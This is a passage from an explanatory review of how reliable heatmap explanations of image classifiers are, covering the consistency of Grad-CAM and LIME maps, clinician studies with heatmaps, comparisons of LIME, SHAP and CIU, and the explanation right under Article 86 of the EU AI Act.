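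Networks that made similar predictions did not necessarily produce similar explanations. The researchers trained each network ten times and compared the explanation maps using correlations, where 1 means identical patterns. Average correlations within an architecture ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 for Grad-CAM and from 0.76 to 0.88 for LIME. Correlations between architectures were low to moderate for Grad-CAM and low for LIME. For a third method, which hides squares of different sizes, they were close to zero except between two closely related networks, VGG16 and VGG19.

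A psychologist could misread heatmaps from these two VGG networks. People's ratings of authenticity and technical quality correlated at 0.84, so a network could predict authenticity by judging quality, and the VGG networks did. After the researchers removed the part of the ratings that quality could explain, the VGG predictions had almost no remaining correlation with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03), compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for the other four networks. A VGG heatmap might therefore be perfectly faithful to the network and still not show what makes a picture look authentic to people.

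This problem did not show up in LIME's surrogate fit. The average R² was between 0.44 and 0.60, with the highest values for the VGG networks. The true fit may be lower, since LIME used up to 150 patches and 1,200 masks. If the researchers measured the fit on those same masks, adjusting R² for the 150 patches would reduce 0.44 to about 0.36.

Averaging the predictions of all 60 trained networks raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.73. Hiding squares one at a time took hours per image for this ensemble, so the researchers tried LIME as a faster substitute. LIME's fit rose to between 0.6 and 0.7, but its maps had a correlation of only 0.5 to 0.6 with the slower maps, and the researchers rejected it for this purpose. The slower maps are not ground truth, though, and some disagreement is expected because the two methods hide different shapes and fill them with different colours.

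The experiment shows that a map from one successful network is weak evidence about human perception. The maps could still be accurate, because networks that rely on different cues should have different maps. A researcher who had tried only one architecture would have found stable maps and might have had no reason to doubt them. This harm is inferred, since the study does not trace any published error to such a map.

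### Clinicians who see heatmaps

The evidence from medicine is more direct because researchers can measure whether diagnoses get better or worse. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) recruited 40 radiographers and 54 radiography students. Each participant received three arm or hand examinations, chosen at random from a set of 21. They judged each X-ray image first without help and then with a Grad-CAM heatmap, before seeing the AI's diagnosis and its stated confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, so the researchers had many cases of wrong advice to study.

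| Examinations | Accuracy without AI | With heatmap | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI correct | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI incorrect | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Abnormality present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |

Heatmaps did not improve accuracy even when the AI was correct. When an abnormality was present, accuracy fell significantly after participants saw the heatmap, from 65.9% to 57.6% in the paper's statistical test, which weights students and radiographers equally. The AI's diagnosis improved accuracy when it was right. When it was wrong, accuracy ended about five points below the unaided level, though this change was not statistically significant. Students said they had changed their minds after 23.5% of the heatmaps, and radiographers after 14.3%.

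The experiment shows that accuracy dropped when participants saw the heatmaps, but not why. The researchers did not measure whether the heatmaps were faithful, and a faithful map of such a poor classifier could easily point to the wrong place. Participants also lacked important information, because they saw which area had influenced the AI before they knew its verdict. Nobody looked at the images twice without a heatmap, so part of the drop may come from participants changing their minds on a second look. Many participants used their phones, which may explain why their unaided accuracy was so low.

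By contrast, radiologists did better with heatmaps in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*. Three radiologists read 912 images without heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they took about a quarter less time. Familiarity with the images probably accounts for some of the improvement, because the reading with heatmaps always came second. The heatmaps failed to mark tumours properly in only three to five cases, so they may have helped simply by showing where the tumour was, which an ordinary detection program could also do. With so few failures, the study provides little evidence about what happens when the map is wrong.

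Wrong advice can strongly affect clinicians' judgments. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. An explanation meant to protect clinicians from bad advice has to counter an effect this large. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations can do so in a 2023 *JAMA* study in which clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases and chest X-rays. Image explanations did not significantly reduce the harm done by a deliberately biased model.

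### LIME and its rivals on medical images

Knapič, Malhi and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision Support System in the Medical Domain*, compared LIME with two alternatives on images from a capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a tiny camera. The alternatives were SHAP and a method called contextual importance and utility (CIU), which involves no surrogate. CIU varies one feature while holding the others fixed:

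importance = (highest score − lowest score while the feature varies) / (full range of possible scores)

utility = (actual score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

For the toy detectors, this importance equals the drop in score when one part is hidden, so CIU also assigns 0 to each of EITHER's two wheels.

Sixty people without medical backgrounds, 20 per method, judged whether each of 16 images showed bleeding, first without explanations and then with them. They also judged whether 12 further explanations were correct, five of which were incorrect.

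| Method | Correct diagnoses without explanations (of 16) | With explanations (of 16) | Explanations judged correctly (of 12) | Satisfaction (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 13.95 | 14.15 | 8.85 | 2.00 |
| SHAP | 14.05 | 13.40 | 8.65 | 3.20 |
| CIU | 14.30 | 14.90 | 10.25 | 3.75 |

None of the three methods significantly changed the number of correct diagnoses. People were already right about 14 times out of 16, which left little room for improvement. CIU's advantage over LIME in the last test is uncertain because a table gives p = 0.018, while the text gives 0.120, the value that the table lists for the diagnoses. The results support a preference for CIU's display more than a claim that it improves decisions, and they do not show how doctors would respond.

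*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*, by Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan, compares LIME, SHAP and RISE explanations of a classifier that was right on 96% of 56 test mammograms. The three methods explained the classifier very differently. Any two shared between 22% and 28% of their most important pixels on average, and all three shared only 9%. Two radiologists scored the explanations of ten images from 0 to 3 for how well they matched the medically relevant areas. The averages were 0.40 for LIME, 0.65 for SHAP and 0.75 for RISE, and no explanation received a 3.

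All three methods tended to highlight the empty background on the same images. Rafferty and colleagues attribute this to a fault in the methods, because the classifier was so accurate. But a classifier that relied on a shortcut would also be accurate on similar test images, and methods that disagree about almost everything else might agree on the background because the classifier used it. A radiologist who dismissed those maps as medically absurd could miss the most useful warning in the study, that the classifier may rely on the background.

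### What a legal duty to explain requires

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them significantly. It applies when an organisation bases the decision on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which covers fields such as employment and education. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the right also applies when a person makes the final decision, whereas Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation covers only fully automated decisions.

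Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable. Shortly before that date, the EU adopted amendments known as the AI Omnibus. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these postpone the rules that classify and regulate Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The postponed rules are in Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right appears to have applied since August 2026. But it depends on a high-risk classification whose rules do not yet apply, so it is uncertain how much anyone can do with it before December 2027.

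Many image classifiers fall outside Article 86. The online marketplace's classifier that rejects a photograph as fake probably does, because Annex III does not list that use. AI in medical devices falls mainly under a different annex, with a deadline of 2 August 2028 according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Article 86 applies more clearly to a system that monitors students by webcam during an exam and flags suspected cheating.

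Suppose a university sends an accused student a picture with the hand and part of the desk highlighted. The picture does not show the score, the alarm threshold, whether an examiner reviewed the case or what other evidence counted. The picture alone is therefore unlikely to meet the duty, even if every attribution is correct. It could illustrate a written explanation that covers those points.

An incomplete sum could mislead the student further. Suppose the system raises its score from 0 to 1 only when it detects all six patches. LIME's attributions then total just 0.19, and the student might conclude that four fifths of the case against them lay elsewhere, when covering any one of the patches would have cleared them. To contest the decision, the student needs to know what would have changed it, which even complete attributions would not reveal.

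US credit law is more explicit about faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues argue that both the regulation and its purpose require a lender's stated reasons for a refusal to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. They examined a bank's proposed procedure, which chooses the reasons with the largest average contribution, measured by a form of Shapley value. The legal setting justifies some choices in this procedure but leaves others open. An auditor should therefore ask which reference and comparisons the lender used to produce the stated reasons, since the lender could otherwise pick the explanation that is hardest to contest.

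### When a rough explanation is enough

A rough map can still be useful if it prompts a test that settles the question. A map highlighting the snow behind the wolves only had to give the developer the idea of trying photographs of huskies in snow. The equivalent test in the watermark study, using images on which the watermark no longer predicts the class, easily separated the confounded networks from the balanced ones, although their heatmaps looked almost the same.

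*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) includes this step in its audit. It maps the regions where a network seems to rely on shortcuts, then alters those regions in the test images to see whether the network's performance changes.

Clinicians can use a map as a warning in a similar way. *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning* advised radiologists that a prediction might be unreliable if the heatmap concentrated on areas outside the tumour. A heatmap centred on the tumour does not show that the prediction is reliable, because it may be centred there only because the tumour stands out.

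In such cases, a false alarm leads only to one extra test or a closer look. A missed shortcut is worse, because nobody runs a test when the map raises no suspicion. A rough explanation is therefore good enough when someone can easily check what it suggests, without relying on the same explanation method, before the decision takes effect. It does not prove that a classifier has no shortcuts.

Developers can usually meet these conditions before they release a classifier, but the student accused of cheating cannot, because they have no access to the system. The university would have to run the test for them and report both the score with the highlighted region hidden and what it used to replace that region.
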